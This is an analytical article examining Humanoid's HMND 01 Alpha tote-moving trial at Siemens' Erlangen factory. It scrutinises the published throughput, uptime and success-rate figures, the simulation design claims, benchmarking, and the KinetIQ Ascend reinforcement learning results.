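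A higher centre of gravity limits how hard a wheeled robot can brake. If the centre is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *d* behind the front wheels, the robot starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds

*a* = *g* *d* / *h*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Take 30 centimetres for *d* and 80 centimetres for *h*, both invented for this example. The limit is then 3.7 metres per second squared, and from its top speed of 2 metres a second the robot needs at least 54 centimetres to stop. If heavier arms raise the centre to 110 centimetres, it needs 75. Discovering this on a physical robot could mean ordering parts and rebuilding it, which takes weeks. In a simulation, the engineers change a few numbers and run the test again. They build the robot once a design performs well.

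Humanoid says it used simulation to compare motors, joint strengths and mass distributions, look for good camera positions and try six leg designs for the two-legged robot. The simulation remained useful after the first robots were built. Simulated robots accept the same commands as the real ones and return the same kinds of data, so engineers can test new control software in simulation and then switch to a physical robot.

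### Seven months instead of two years?

Humanoid says simulation helped it design its first alpha prototypes in seven months, compared with a typical 18 to 24, and Siemens and Nvidia have repeated the claim. The faster design is the most concrete benefit that any of the three companies attributes to Nvidia's software in this project.

The "typical" figure of 18 to 24 months is the weak part of the comparison, because none of the three companies gives a source for it or names the robots that took that long. They also describe the seven months differently, which matters because a team can finish designing a robot months before it has one that works. Humanoid wrote that it "designed" the prototypes in that time, while Siemens wrote of prototype development and Nvidia of hardware development.

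The comparison depends even more on when the count starts. Sokolov founded Humanoid in May 2024, and the company unveiled the wheeled robot sixteen months later, in September 2025. Some of that time must have gone into hiring and early planning. But if the 18 to 24 months at other companies include such work, Humanoid's lead shrinks to two to eight months.

The project also went quickly for other reasons. The designers didn't have to make the robot balance because it had wheels, and the company had hired people who had built robots elsewhere. It had $50 million from its founder, according to Wessling, and more than 170 staff by about the time of the launch. The two-legged model took only five months, even though legs are harder to design. Sokolov told Wessling that the company could reuse the head, torso and arms from the wheeled robot. Reuse can't explain the speed of the first project,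 but it shows how much development time depends on what a company already has.

Nvidia's software frameworks are open, so other robot makers can use them too. Agility Robotics' *Powering the Future of Robotics with NVIDIA Jetson Thor* describes a simulation-first workflow with Isaac Lab for its Digit robot. If the companies behind the "typical" figure also designed their robots in simulation, something else must account for the difference. Thor can't explain much of it, because it went on general sale on 25 August 2025, shortly before Humanoid unveiled the HMND 01, although Humanoid may have had an early unit.

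Simulation very likely saved Humanoid some rebuilding. The companies have published nothing that would let anyone estimate how many months it saved.

### Simulated walking and real lifting

Isaac Lab trains control software in simulation. It runs many copies of a simulated robot at once, and a learning program uses their combined experience to improve a single policy, the neural network that chooses the movements. Wessling reports that the two-legged Alpha's policy gathered 52.5 million seconds of simulated walking in two days, about 300 times as much as one real robot could gather in that time. The robot took its first real steps after 3.2 million seconds of this training, or about 37 days' worth.

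According to Humanoid's February overview, only walking control is trained in simulation, and the wheeled HMND 01 Alpha has no legs. The launch note lists about 15,000 hours of simulated experience for both the wheeled and two-legged models. That figure probably comes from the two-legged robot alone, because its reported 52.5 million seconds of training equals 14,583 hours, so it is weak evidence that Humanoid trained the wheeled robot's arms in simulation.

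Humanoid may have tried this anyway. In January it wrote that Isaac Lab was improving both movement and object handling. But in February it still described reinforcement learning for handling as a long-term bet, and had focused on a type of VLA that makes such training easier. Isaac Lab probably contributed little to the tote lift at Erlangen.

Walking is easier to simulate than lifting a tote because, on a flat floor, the result depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. Humanoid measures it carefully, so it needs to vary conditions such as friction only slightly during training. Developers with less accurate models have to vary these conditions more widely, and the resulting policies tend to be more cautious.

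Lifting also depends on the tote. The rim may be slippery, the sides may bend, or the tote may catch on the one below. If the simulation gets any of this wrong, a grip that works in simulation can fail in the factory. A demonstration with a real tote avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on simulated physics.

Nvidia's data-centre chips probably contributed more to the lift. In January Humanoid wrote that the chips had cut the final stage of training a VLA to a few hours, and that the company could train a policy from scratch and put it on a robot within 24 hours. It didn't say whether the 24 hours included recording demonstrations.

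Isaac Sim was also useful for the wheeled robot, mainly for designing its body and testing its navigation. These tests included SLAM, a technique for mapping the robot's surroundings and working out its position at the same time.

### What a robot needs from a factory

A worker carrying a tote can see that the conveyor is full, step aside for a vehicle and hear from a colleague that another batch is more urgent. A robot can do some of this using its cameras, but in a busy factory it also needs information from other machines.

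The conveyor is run by an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, applies its program and switches motors on or off, often completing each cycle within a few milliseconds. Engineers can program it to signal a robot when the pickup point is free and the belt has stopped.

If a robot and a driverless vehicle enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends, they may block each other indefinitely. Traffic software can prevent this by reserving the aisle for one of them. Production software determines which parts a line needs next, and therefore which tote should move first.

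The network that carries these messages must cover the robot's whole route and keep outsiders from controlling the machines. Before the robot starts, engineers can use a digital twin of the work area to test a new route or a different place for the conveyor.

The following exchange is an invented illustration for a single tote. It is not a record of what happened at Erlangen.

| Second | From | To | Message |
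|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | production software | robot fleet software | move a tote from the stack to the conveyor |
| 1 | robot fleet software | robot | start the job |
| 24 | robot | traffic software | request the aisle |
| 25 | traffic software | robot | aisle reserved, driverless vehicle waiting |
| 38 | robot | conveyor PLC | ready to place a tote |
| 39 | conveyor PLC | robot | pickup point empty, belt stopped |
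| 47 | robot | conveyor PLC | tote down, hands clear |
| 58 | robot | traffic software | aisle free |
| 59 | robot fleet software | production software | tote delivered |

The message at second 47 is the riskiest one to lose. If it doesn't arrive, the PLC has to keep the belt stopped, because starting it could drag the tote along while the robot is still holding it. Engineers therefore program the PLC to treat a missing message as "not clear". This is safer, but a poor network then stops the work repeatedly. At 60 moves an hour, waiting two extra seconds for each tote adds up to two minutes an hour.

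Humanoid designed the top layer of KinetIQ for such connections. According to Humanoid, this layer can request guidance from a factory's systems when a situation is unclear. Siemens also offers fleet management, so a customer with both products would have to choose which one assigns work to the robots.

### Did Siemens connect the robot to its factory?

Siemens sells products for these connections through Xcelerator, its digital business platform. In April it listed digital twins, AI-based perception, interfaces between PLCs and robots, fleet management, industrial networks and drives, which control electric motors. Siemens wrote that it "provides this critical layer" when discussing humanoid robots in general, but it did not say that its engineers had connected HMND 01 Alpha to any of these products.

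Deepu Talla, a vice president at Nvidia, came closest to saying so. In the same release, he described Siemens as "providing the industrial integration backbone" and referred to "this deployment", but didn't name a system that the robot had used.

Accounts of the trial that focus on the task don't mention such a connection. In January Humanoid mentioned neither Xcelerator nor a PLC link. Siemens' *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026), published in its online Xcelerator community the day before the April release, describes both phases of the trial and its results but no connection to an Xcelerator product, though it would have been an obvious place to mention one. In June Siemens repeated the product list without adding details about Erlangen.

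Apart from Talla's general remark, there is no published evidence that the listed products were used in the test. Some press reports nonetheless treated the list as a description of the test. Ticong (2026), in *Siemens Runs Live Factory Test of Nvidia-Powered Humanoid Robot*, wrote that Siemens "handled the industrial layer" with Xcelerator and then listed the products. Readers of the April release could easily draw this conclusion because the sales description directly follows the test results.

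The published task didn't require a connection. One robot emptying one stack needs little coordination, and the totes could go onto the conveyor in the order they came off the stack. The robot's cameras could check whether the pickup point was free, and the workers collecting totes could keep it clear. If all the control software ran on board, the robot didn't need a network to move. The conveyor may well have used Siemens controllers and drives, since Siemens makes drives in this factory, but a robot can put a tote on a conveyor without exchanging signals with it.

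A trial without these connections would still be a fair test of lifting and placing totes, but a much weaker test of whether the robot could fit into a factory where vehicles block its path and priorities change. Siemens wrote that a robot without deep integration "remains an isolated feature", and on the published evidence that may describe HMND 01 Alpha at Erlangen.

### The partnership between Siemens and Nvidia

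At the CES technology fair in January 2026, Siemens and Nvidia announced plans for "fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", with Erlangen as the first model. Software would continuously test possible improvements on a digital twin of the factory and apply the successful ones in the factory itself. Siemens later presented the robot trial as building on this partnership, but the trial had ended by mid-January at the latest, so the new agreement can hardly have shaped it. The companies' earlier cooperation may have influenced it, since that began in 2022, according to Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world*.

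Most of the progress announced since then concerns inspection and planning. In October Siemens said that it was training inspection cameras on AI-generated images of new circuit boards before the first boards existed, and that this reduced engineering effort by up to 85 percent. Previously, staff had to stop production for several hours to teach the system each new board, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*. Siemens also introduced an AI agent that proposes production plans to human planners and could cut costs by up to 20 percent. The company is investing €500 million in the site through 2030, but the new systems it announced in October did not include a humanoid robot.

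## What do the published figures mean?

In January Humanoid reported that the robot at Erlangen moved 60 totes an hour, handled two tote sizes, ran autonomously for more than 30 minutes without stopping, and had more than eight hours of uptime. It also reported overall and autonomous pick-and-place success rates above 90 percent. These results are plausible for a robot of this kind. But a factory manager couldn't use them to predict how the robot would perform on a normal working day, because the companies haven't published how many totes it tried to move or how often a person had to help.

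### Targets or measurements?

Most of the figures are lower limits. "More than 30 minutes" could mean 31 minutes or three hours, and "above 90%" could mean 91% or 99%. Humanoid described the throughput, tote sizes, continuous run and uptime as "target metrics" that the robot had met in full. These figures are therefore probably the values the partners agreed on beforehand, and the measured values may have been higher. Humanoid listed the success rates separately as indicators, but in April Siemens also counted the autonomous success rate as a target.

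A test at Ford's innovation centre in Cologne supports this reading. Five days after the Erlangen announcement, Humanoid (2026) reported that an HMND 01 Alpha had moved totes between workstations there, and this time the company gave both targets and results. The robot made 83 picks an hour against an expected 50, and it worked without interruption for an hour, "twice the target". The target at Ford was therefore 30 minutes, the same figure as at Erlangen, and Humanoid may use it as a standard goal for its trials.

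The robot at Erlangen may have run for longer than 30 minutes, but probably not for much longer. Humanoid advertised a full hour at Ford, so it would probably have reported a similar run at Siemens. It also reported 97 percent autonomous success at Ford, but only "above 90%" at Erlangen. This inference relies on what Humanoid left unreported, and Siemens may have preferred to keep the exact numbers private.

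Humanoid also didn't state the period over which the throughput figure applied. A robot that moves 30 totes in one good half-hour works at a rate of 60 an hour, and so does one that moves 480 in eight hours. An average can also hide long waits for the people at the conveyor. If 57 moves take 50 seconds each and three take a little over four minutes each, the total is still 60 in an hour.

### Eight hours of uptime, half an hour alone

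Uptime includes time when a machine is only ready to run, so a robot waiting beside an empty stack for more totes counts as up, and so does one that a person has just freed from a jam. Continuous autonomous operation is a stricter measure because it ends when somebody has to step in. Humanoid reported both, and the uptime figure is 16 times the autonomous one.

Other journalists merged the two figures, as Min and The Next Web did. Ticong correctly reported that the robot "stayed operational" for that long, but then described it as moving totes "at a sustained rate over a full working stretch". The title of HVG's Hungarian article, *Napi 8 órán át pakoltattak óránként 60 ládát gy emberszabású robottal* (2026), roughly means that people had a humanoid robot load 60 crates an hour for eight hours a day. That would be 480 crates a day, a total that neither Humanoid nor Siemens has published.

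In April, Siemens left out the 30-minute figure. It also described the robot as working autonomously and listed the throughput, uptime and success rate together in the next sentence, which made the mistake even easier to make. The Robot Report kept the two figures apart in its coverage of the January announcement.

A company that had achieved an eight-hour autonomous run would have reported it, because it would have been far more impressive than anything else on the January list. However, the published figure of "more than 30 minutes" doesn't strictly rule out such a run.

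It is also unclear whether the eight hours were the uptime on one day, on every day or over the whole two weeks. In June, Siemens wrote in its Hungarian release that the robot's "daily operating time exceeded 8 hours". If this is more than a loose paraphrase, the robot was in use for about the length of a shift each day, which is a better result than eight hours in total. The figure still doesn't show how much of that time people spent helping the robot.

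Factories usually express uptime as availability, which is uptime divided by the time the machine was scheduled to work. Eight hours of uptime is an availability of 89 percent if the machine was scheduled for nine hours, but 10 percent if it was scheduled for 80. The companies published the uptime but not the scheduled time, so nobody outside the project can calculate the robot's availability.

Long running times are hard to interpret elsewhere in robotics too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses a robot that made espresso for 13 hours and points out that duration and outcomes alone don't establish uptime or the cost of interventions. It recommends reporting interventions per operating hour.

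A 30-minute run at Erlangen also needed a supply of totes. Assuming each tote was 25 centimetres high, a two-metre stack held eight. At 60 moves an hour, the robot would empty a stack in eight minutes and go through almost four in half an hour. Somebody may have brought new stacks while the robot was working, or several may have stood ready. Bringing totes is normal factory work and wouldn't count as an intervention, but whether the run was "continuous" depends on how the team treated the pauses between stacks.

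### How does a four-hour battery last eight hours?

Humanoid gives an average run time of four hours, so the robot almost certainly stopped to charge during eight hours of uptime. Neither company has explained how charging worked at Erlangen. In Oitzman's comparison of the two models, only the two-legged one has a swappable battery. This suggests that the wheeled robot at Erlangen drove to a charger rather than having its battery changed, though the comparison isn't about the trial.

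Light work could make one charge last longer, but probably not twice as long. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute for manufacturing engineering, measured the battery life of the Unitree G1, a much smaller robot with legs. The G1 lasted 2 hours 49 minutes standing still, 55 percent longer than the 1 hour 49 minutes it lasted when it alternated between standing and walking. The same gain would take HMND 01 Alpha from four hours to a little over six, but its gain would probably be smaller because it would still be moving a tote every minute.

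The number of totes the robot could have moved depends on whether the eight hours of uptime include charging. If they exclude a one-hour charge, for example, the robot needed at least nine hours on site and could have moved up to 480 totes. If they include it, the robot worked for seven hours and moved at most 420. A charging robot isn't normally ready to run, so a strict definition of uptime would exclude charging.

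Charging time matters more in continuous production. According to humanoid.guide, Humanoid is designing the robot to work 20 hours a day. With a four-hour run time, it would need five charges a day, all within the remaining four hours. Each charge could take at most 48 minutes, including the drive to the charger and back.

### What 90 percent means over a shift

At one move a minute, the robot makes up to 480 moves in an eight-hour shift. A success rate "above 90%" allows up to 48 failures per shift, or about one every ten minutes. At 97%, there would be about 14.

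These sums assume that every failed attempt leaves a tote unmoved, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot misses the rim, tries again and lifts the tote. Someone counting grips records a failure and a success, while someone counting totes records only a success. If each try works 90 percent of the time, and a miss doesn't make the next try any harder, two tries are enough for 99 percent of totes:

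1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

About five totes in a shift would then need a person instead of 48. Humanoid hasn't published whether it counted grips or totes.

Humanoid also hasn't defined the difference between "overall" and "autonomous" success. Presumably the overall rate includes totes that the robot moved with human help. If the robot made 100 attempts, completing 85 alone and ten with help and failing at five, the overall rate would be 95 percent. The autonomous rate would be 85 percent if Humanoid counted all the attempts, but 94 percent if it left out the ten with human help, because the robot completed 85 of the remaining 90. Both rates would then be above 90 percent, even though the robot didn't complete 15 of its 100 attempts alone. There is no evidence that Humanoid calculated the rate this way, but readers can't rule it out without a definition.

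The success rate also determines how long the robot can be expected to work without a mistake. If each move succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the moves before it, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success rate | Failures expected in 480 moves | Chance of 30 successes in a row | Chance of 480 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 4% | practically zero |
| 95% | 24 | 21% | practically zero |
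| 97% | 14 | 40% | practically zero |
| 99% | 5 | 74% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 97% | 62% |

Humanoid reported half an hour of continuous work, which corresponds to thirty moves. A robot that succeeds on 90 percent of moves has only a 4 percent chance of completing thirty without a failure. At first sight, the 30-minute run is therefore good evidence that the true success rate at Erlangen was well above 90 percent.

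That conclusion holds only if the partners chose the half-hour in advance. In a two-week trial, the robot had many chances to produce a good one. The average number of moves before the first unbroken series of 30 is

(1 − *p*<sup>30</sup>) / ((1 − *p*) *p*<sup>30</sup>),

which comes to about 226 for *p* = 0.9. At 60 moves an hour, that is less than four hours' work. Over a full 480 moves, the chance of at least one such series is about 90 percent. So if Humanoid reported the best half-hour of the trial, a robot with a success rate of only 90 percent would very probably have achieved it too.

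The robot could also have recovered from its own mistakes. KinetIQ is designed to retry a lift that isn't making progress. If the team counts grips, a missed grip followed by a successful one lowers the success rate without ending the autonomous run. The Ford results fit this explanation. At 97 percent success and 83 picks an hour, the robot would fail two or three times an hour on average, and the chance of an hour with no failures is 8 percent. Humanoid reported an uninterrupted hour, so the robot probably recovered by itself, unless this was an unusually good hour.

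One move isn't fully independent of the next, because a crooked stack can cause several failures in a row and a neat one can make a whole series easy. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a test of control models on a real robot arm, treats all the moves within one run as a group when calculating uncertainty, because they share the same starting arrangement and lighting. When failures cluster, long stretches without a failure and stretches with many failures are both more common than the table suggests.

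### How many attempts were there?

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. One common version is the Wilson interval. If the robot succeeds in a share *q* of *n* attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

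( *q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

with *z* = 1.96.

If the robot succeeds in 27 of 30 attempts, the observed rate is 90 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 74 to 97 percent, so the true rate could be low enough that about one tote in four fails. With 432 successes in 480 attempts, the observed rate is the same and the interval narrows to 87 to 92 percent. Even with 30 successes in 30 attempts, the lower end is 89 percent, so half an hour without a failure isn't quite enough to establish a true rate above 90 percent.

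Arkhangelskiy calculates that measuring a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 attempts. That figure is for a rate near 50 percent, where the uncertainty is greatest. Near 90 percent, the same calculation gives about 140 attempts, which a robot moving 60 totes an hour would make in less than two and a half hours. If HMND 01 Alpha worked for even a small part of its two weeks at Erlangen, Humanoid should have had plenty of attempts. Publishing the number of attempts would probably have strengthened its claim.

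Roboticists are generally careless about this. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 research papers that tested similar control models on real robots and found that they typically made 10 to 20 attempts per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, says that about 100 attempts are needed for a margin of error of ten percentage points in the worst case. By these standards, Humanoid's release is not unusually vague for the field, though many of the papers at least give the number of attempts.

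*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. The Erlangen trial used two tote sizes, so even thousands of moves wouldn't show a buyer how the robot would handle a third size or a tote with a broken handle.

### Weights, distances and human pace

Humanoid gives the two sizes of tote used at Erlangen but not their weight. It has published more detail about other trials. At Ford the totes carried eight kilograms. Humanoid's *HMND 01 Alpha goes to work*, about a trial with the software company SAP and the car-industry supplier Martur Fompak, reports three types of tote and an eight-kilogram limit for both arms together. At 60 moves an hour, the robot would shift 120 kilograms an hour if each tote weighed two kilograms, and 900 if each weighed 15 kilograms, its maximum load. The heavier job would save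 workers much more lifting, but it would be harder on the robot's motors and grip.

The published figures also omit the distance from the stack to the conveyor. At its top speed of two metres a second, the robot covers 120 metres in a minute, there and back, so the conveyor must have been less than 60 metres away even if lifting and placing took no time, and it was probably much closer. The distance matters when comparing robots because one that drives five metres to the conveyor can reach 60 moves an hour with slower arms than one that drives 20.

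Neither company has published how fast a person does the same job at the same station. According to humanoid.guide, Humanoid claims about 80 percent of human speed and success on some core tasks, up from about 60. If the robot worked at 80 percent of human speed at Erlangen, a person would move 75 totes an hour there. If it worked at 60 percent, a person would move 100. These figures are only illustrations, because the claim isn't about Erlangen and the robot has changed since the trial. A worker with a trolley might also move several totes at once, which would make the comparison much worse for the robot.

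The published figures also don't include what went wrong when a move failed. A missed grip may delay work by only a few seconds, but a dropped tote can scatter parts across the floor and block the conveyor. Ten dropped totes would lower the success rate by the same amount as ten missed grips, even though they would disrupt a factory more.

### Counting interventions

The number of interventions would tell a factory more than any other missing figure, because it determines how closely somebody has to watch the robot. Engineers often express it as the mean time between interventions, which is the length of a run divided by the number of times a person had to help. If the robot tries to move one tote every *t* minutes, succeeds with probability *p* and recovers from a share *r* of its failures without help, the mean time between interventions is

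*M* = *t* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

A robot that makes one move a minute, succeeds 90 percent of the time and never recovers by itself needs help every ten minutes on average. If it recovers from two-thirds of its failures, it needs help every 30 minutes, and if it recovers from nine-tenths, every 100 minutes. The published success rate is compatible with all three recovery rates. Without any recovery, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.8 percent to average eight hours between interventions.

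*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by the robot company Tommoro Robotics, applies this measure to a real robot. For an hour, a two-armed robot repeatedly took objects out of two bins and dropped them into a box passing on a conveyor. An operator stepped in whenever a cycle took too long or the robot had to be stopped, and the paper counts each time as an intervention. The rules also specify when staff may refill or reshuffle the bins, so that a robot doesn't get an easier job simply because staff tidied them.

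Tommoro's control model completed 124 cycles in the hour, with an average of 137.4 seconds between interventions and a success rate of 82.7 percent. Readers can check these numbers against each other, which they cannot do with the Erlangen figures. Dividing the hour's 3,600 seconds by 137.4 gives about 26 interventions. Adding those to the 124 successes gives 150 attempts, and 124 out of 150 is the reported 82.7 percent.

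The paper's simulated tests also show why a success rate isn't enough to judge a robot's performance. Tommoro trained one version of its model on demonstrations with the easy movements sped up, and compared it with a version trained at the original pace. The faster version completed 572.6 tasks an hour instead of 250.5, and its success rate rose slightly, from 76.8 to 78.5 percent. But the average time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because the robot made more attempts each hour and so failed more often. In a factory, that could mean more output but also more work for the supervisor.

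The mean time between interventions doesn't show how long each one lasts. Six interventions an hour take one minute of a person's time if each lasts ten seconds, and half an hour if each lasts five minutes. *I3L* (2026), a paper on training mobile manipulators, therefore reports both how often a person takes over and what share of the time the person is in control. The share matters most when one operator looks after several robots. If each robot needs help 2 percent of the time, one person could in principle look after dozens, but at 50 percent the limit is two.

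Arkhangelskiy proposes recording how long each move takes and plotting the share of moves completed within any given time. The height of the curve at 60 seconds is the share of moves that take a minute or less. If the robot permanently loses some objects, the curve levels off below 100 percent. The curve shows both speed and reliability, including long waits that don't show up in an hourly average.

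The choice of summary figure can change which robot looks best. Arkhangelskiy tested four control models on the same arm, which moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. One model, ACT, ranked first by how often it finished a move faster than a person, but third by average time when unfinished moves were counted as long ones. ACT was often quick but lost more time on difficult moves. A company that can choose its measure after the test can choose a flattering one, so it is better to agree on the measure beforehand, as Humanoid and Siemens apparently did for their targets.

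In this test, people also steered the arm by remote control at the same station, and the best control model took about seven times as long per object as they did. This is a fair way to compare control software because the arm is the same in both cases. A factory would need to compare the robot with a worker carrying the totes by hand, since that is the job the robot would replace.

### An independent benchmark for humanoids

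Buyers have had little independent data on humanoid robots. Scharf (2026) writes in *Entscheidungshilfe für die Industrie*, an article for the German engineering weekly VDI nachrichten, that reliable or comparable figures have been missing until now. Fraunhofer IPA presented a benchmark in May 2026 that is meant to change this. Manufacturers and users can pay the institute to test a robot in one or more of six areas: basic capabilities, complex capabilities, suitability for cleanrooms, functional safety, cybersecurity and energy use.

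The basic tests use force sensors and a 3D tracking system to measure things like walking speed, grip force and the loads a robot can handle. The complex tests include obstacles, stairs, precision and reaction speed. The institute follows existing industrial standards where it can, which makes it possible to compare humanoids with one another and with ordinary automation equipment. It plans to test more robots and collect the results in a database.

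The first robot to go through the whole programme was a Unitree G1 delivered in May 2025. The researchers measured its battery life and found that it kept its balance well. They also found that it could hit an obstacle with a force of more than 500 newtons and that attackers could take control of it over Bluetooth, a flaw that has since been fixed. Outside testing is valuable because manufacturers rarely volunteer results like these.

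Such a test could settle some of the questions about HMND 01 Alpha. The energy module could measure how long the robot runs on one charge while holding a full tote, and the basic tests could check its 15-kilogram limit. But Fraunhofer IPA's published list includes no test in which a robot repeats the same job for hours while somebody counts the interventions. A factory would still have to run that trial itself and log every attempt.

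## Can the success rate be raised far enough for production?

Humanoid wants its robots to succeed in 99.9 percent of attempts, at human speed or faster. At one move a minute, a robot with that success rate would fail about once every two eight-hour shifts, while one at 90 percent would fail 48 times in a single shift. On 25 June 2026 Humanoid published a training method called KinetIQ Ascend, which raised the success rate for lifting totes from about 78 to 99 percent. Results from other companies and laboratories make an improvement of that size believable, but Humanoid has not yet shown a robot working at 99.9 percent.

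The robot at Erlangen almost certainly did not have this training. According to Humanoid, its robots had until then learned to handle objects only by imitating people. The Erlangen figures therefore probably show what imitation learning can achieve on a fairly simple task.

### Why imitation stalls

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains how the small mistakes of a model trained on demonstrations lead to failure. Each mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from those in its training data, which makes another, bigger mistake more likely. Suppose one hand grips a tote too close to the corner. The tote tilts as it rises, and because the operators rarely lifted a tilted tote, the model has no good example to follow.

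Even very rare slips add up. A robot that updates its movements five times a second makes 100 updates in a 20-second lift. If one update in a thousand leads to a mistake it can't recover from, the lift succeeds with a probability of

0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90.

To reach a success rate of 99.9 percent, the robot would have to make such mistakes a hundred times less often. More demonstrations help only a little, because most repeat the same successful lift. Physical Intelligence writes that it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time this way, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

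An operator's corrections work well for obvious mistakes, but the operator has to notice the problem in time, and corrections do little to make the robot faster. *RL-100*, a study of reinforcement learning on real robots by Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), calls the resulting limit an "imitation ceiling". It also limits speed, because the model copies the slow pace of remote control. In *WCM* (2026), a robot trained only by imitation paused often and moved in small steps while folding towels, cleaning a stove and picking up sushi. After reinforcement learning, it completed more tasks an hour.

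According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), imitation is still the usual way to adapt a VLA to a particular robot, and reinforcement learning from robots at work has only recently become practical on a large scale.

### How the robots practise

KinetIQ Ascend starts with a model that has learned a task from demonstrations and already succeeds some of the time. The robot then attempts the task repeatedly, day and night. Its onboard Jetson Thor computer runs the model and sends a record of each attempt to a server. The server updates the model and sends the new version back.

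To improve on the demonstrations, the robot has to try movements that the operators didn't make. During training, the software adds a little random noise at one of the steps in which the flow-matching model calculates a movement. It never adds noise at the last step, because noise there would make the arm jerk. The noise also makes it possible to calculate each movement's probability, which the server needs for the update.

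Trying new movements can damage a robot, so a sensor at the wrist measures the force on the arm. If the force passes a limit, the robot stops and plays its last commands backwards to pull the arm away. The attempt then ends without a reward. The robot triggers this reflex less often as training continues.

The robot receives a reward for completing the task and loses a little for errors that are easy to detect, such as a missed grasp. Humanoid rewards speed indirectly by discounting later rewards, so that a success after *t* seconds counts for only γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ were 0.98, a lift would be worth 0.82 after ten seconds and 0.67 after twenty.

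A second neural network, the critic, estimates how much reward the robot can expect from its current situation. If an attempt goes better than the critic expected, the movements in it have a positive advantage, *A*. If it goes worse, *A* is negative. The server then uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to make movements with a positive advantage more likely. With *ρ* as the new probability of a movement divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

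min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* ).

The clip function keeps *ρ* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, the model gains nothing by making a good movement more than 1.2 times as likely in one round. Without this limit, a few lucky lifts could undo much of what the model had learned from the demonstrations.

Humanoid also had to solve a problem with prefix conditioning, which requires the model to begin each new chunk by repeating a few movements from the old one. The reward didn't depend on this repetition, so the model gradually stopped doing it during training. The arm that wasn't needed for the task began to drift, and training eventually broke down. Humanoid now penalises the model for departing from the prefix, which keeps the arm still.

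The engineers make the robot faster by raising the playback speed in stages. In one run, the average reward was about 0.8 at the original speed. It fell to about 0.4 when they increased the speed by a quarter, then recovered with practice. It fell and recovered again when they raised the speed to 1.5 times the original. If they had gone straight to that speed, the robot would have failed too often to learn from its successes.

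Humanoid does not say who puts the objects back between attempts. Other groups mostly use people. If someone has to return a tote to the table every few seconds, four days of robot time also require a lot of staff time.

### Results on three tasks

Humanoid tested the method on three tasks, using its two-armed Alpha robots.

| | Feeding bearing rings | Handing over bottles | Lifting totes |
|---|---|---|---|
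| Practice on the robot | about 5 days | about 3 days | about 4 days |
| Throughput | 291 to 412 rings an hour (+42%) | +85% | 122 to 279 totes an hour (+129%) |
| Success rate | 60% to 67% of grasps | 80% to 98% of handovers | 77.6% to 98.9% of lifts |
| Average duration | 27.2 to 19.5 seconds a cycle | 35% shorter | 22.9 to 12.8 seconds |

The comparison behind these figures is unusually careful. Conditions around a robot change over several days, so about a tenth of the training attempts used the original model, which had no reinforcement learning. In one run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original model's reward rose just as much, so the increase was not evidence of progress. Humanoid measured all its reported gains against the original model running over the same period, but it has not published the number of test attempts, so nobody else can calculate the uncertainty.

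In the first task, the robot picked steel rings 11 centimetres across out of a cluttered bin and put them on a conveyor. It practised only the picking, which is the hard part, but the whole task became faster. A third of its grasps still failed after training, but the robot tried again, and no operator had to step in during the tests.

In the handover task, the robot took an item from a cluttered tote and gave it to a person. An attempt failed if it took more than 30 seconds or if the robot reported a pick it hadn't made. A faster robot can fit more tries into 30 seconds, so some of the rise in success probably came from speed. The robot practised only with water bottles, but its throughput also rose by 40 percent with snack cans and by 13 percent with small, soft bags. If the same holds for totes, a factory might not need a new training run for every tote size.

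Tote lifting improved the most. The shorter duration alone would have raised throughput by 79 percent, and the higher success rate alone by 27 percent. Together they account for the published gain. The figure of 279 totes an hour almost exactly equals the success rate times 3,600 seconds, divided by the average duration. It therefore seems to leave out the time needed to put the tote back, so it probably isn't a count of totes moved in an hour.

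### How similar is the tote task to the job at Erlangen?

Both jobs require the robot to grip a tote with two arms and lift it. But in the June experiment the tote lay on a table at an arbitrary angle, and an attempt ended once the robot raised it to chest height. The robot didn't have to take the tote off a stack, drive anywhere or place it on a conveyor.

Humanoid measured the 78 percent starting point with a different set-up, and perhaps a different model, from those used at Erlangen, where it reported a success rate above 90 percent. The improvement therefore cannot be added to the Erlangen figure. If lifting and placing each succeeded 98.9 percent of the time, the robot would complete both in 97.8 percent of attempts.

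The gain in speed would also be smaller over a whole move than over the lift alone. If the Erlangen lift took as long as the June one did before training, the new method would save about ten of the sixty seconds each move takes. The robot could then move about 72 totes an hour instead of 60, if driving and placing still took the same time.

Neither Humanoid nor The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) gives a time for a person lifting the same tote by hand. Humanoid's "1.5x" speed is relative to remote-control demonstrations, which are slow. A person can lift a light tote off a table in a few seconds, so the robot's 12.8 seconds is probably still far from human speed.

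### Does more robot time lead to 100 percent?

In a shorter text about the method, Humanoid writes that the trend in training "suggests that our method scales all the way to 100% reliability". The evidence is a graph of the reward during training on one task, with one curve for a simulated robot and another for a real one. The real robot's curve follows the simulated one but ends before reaching 100 percent, a level that only the simulated robot reaches.

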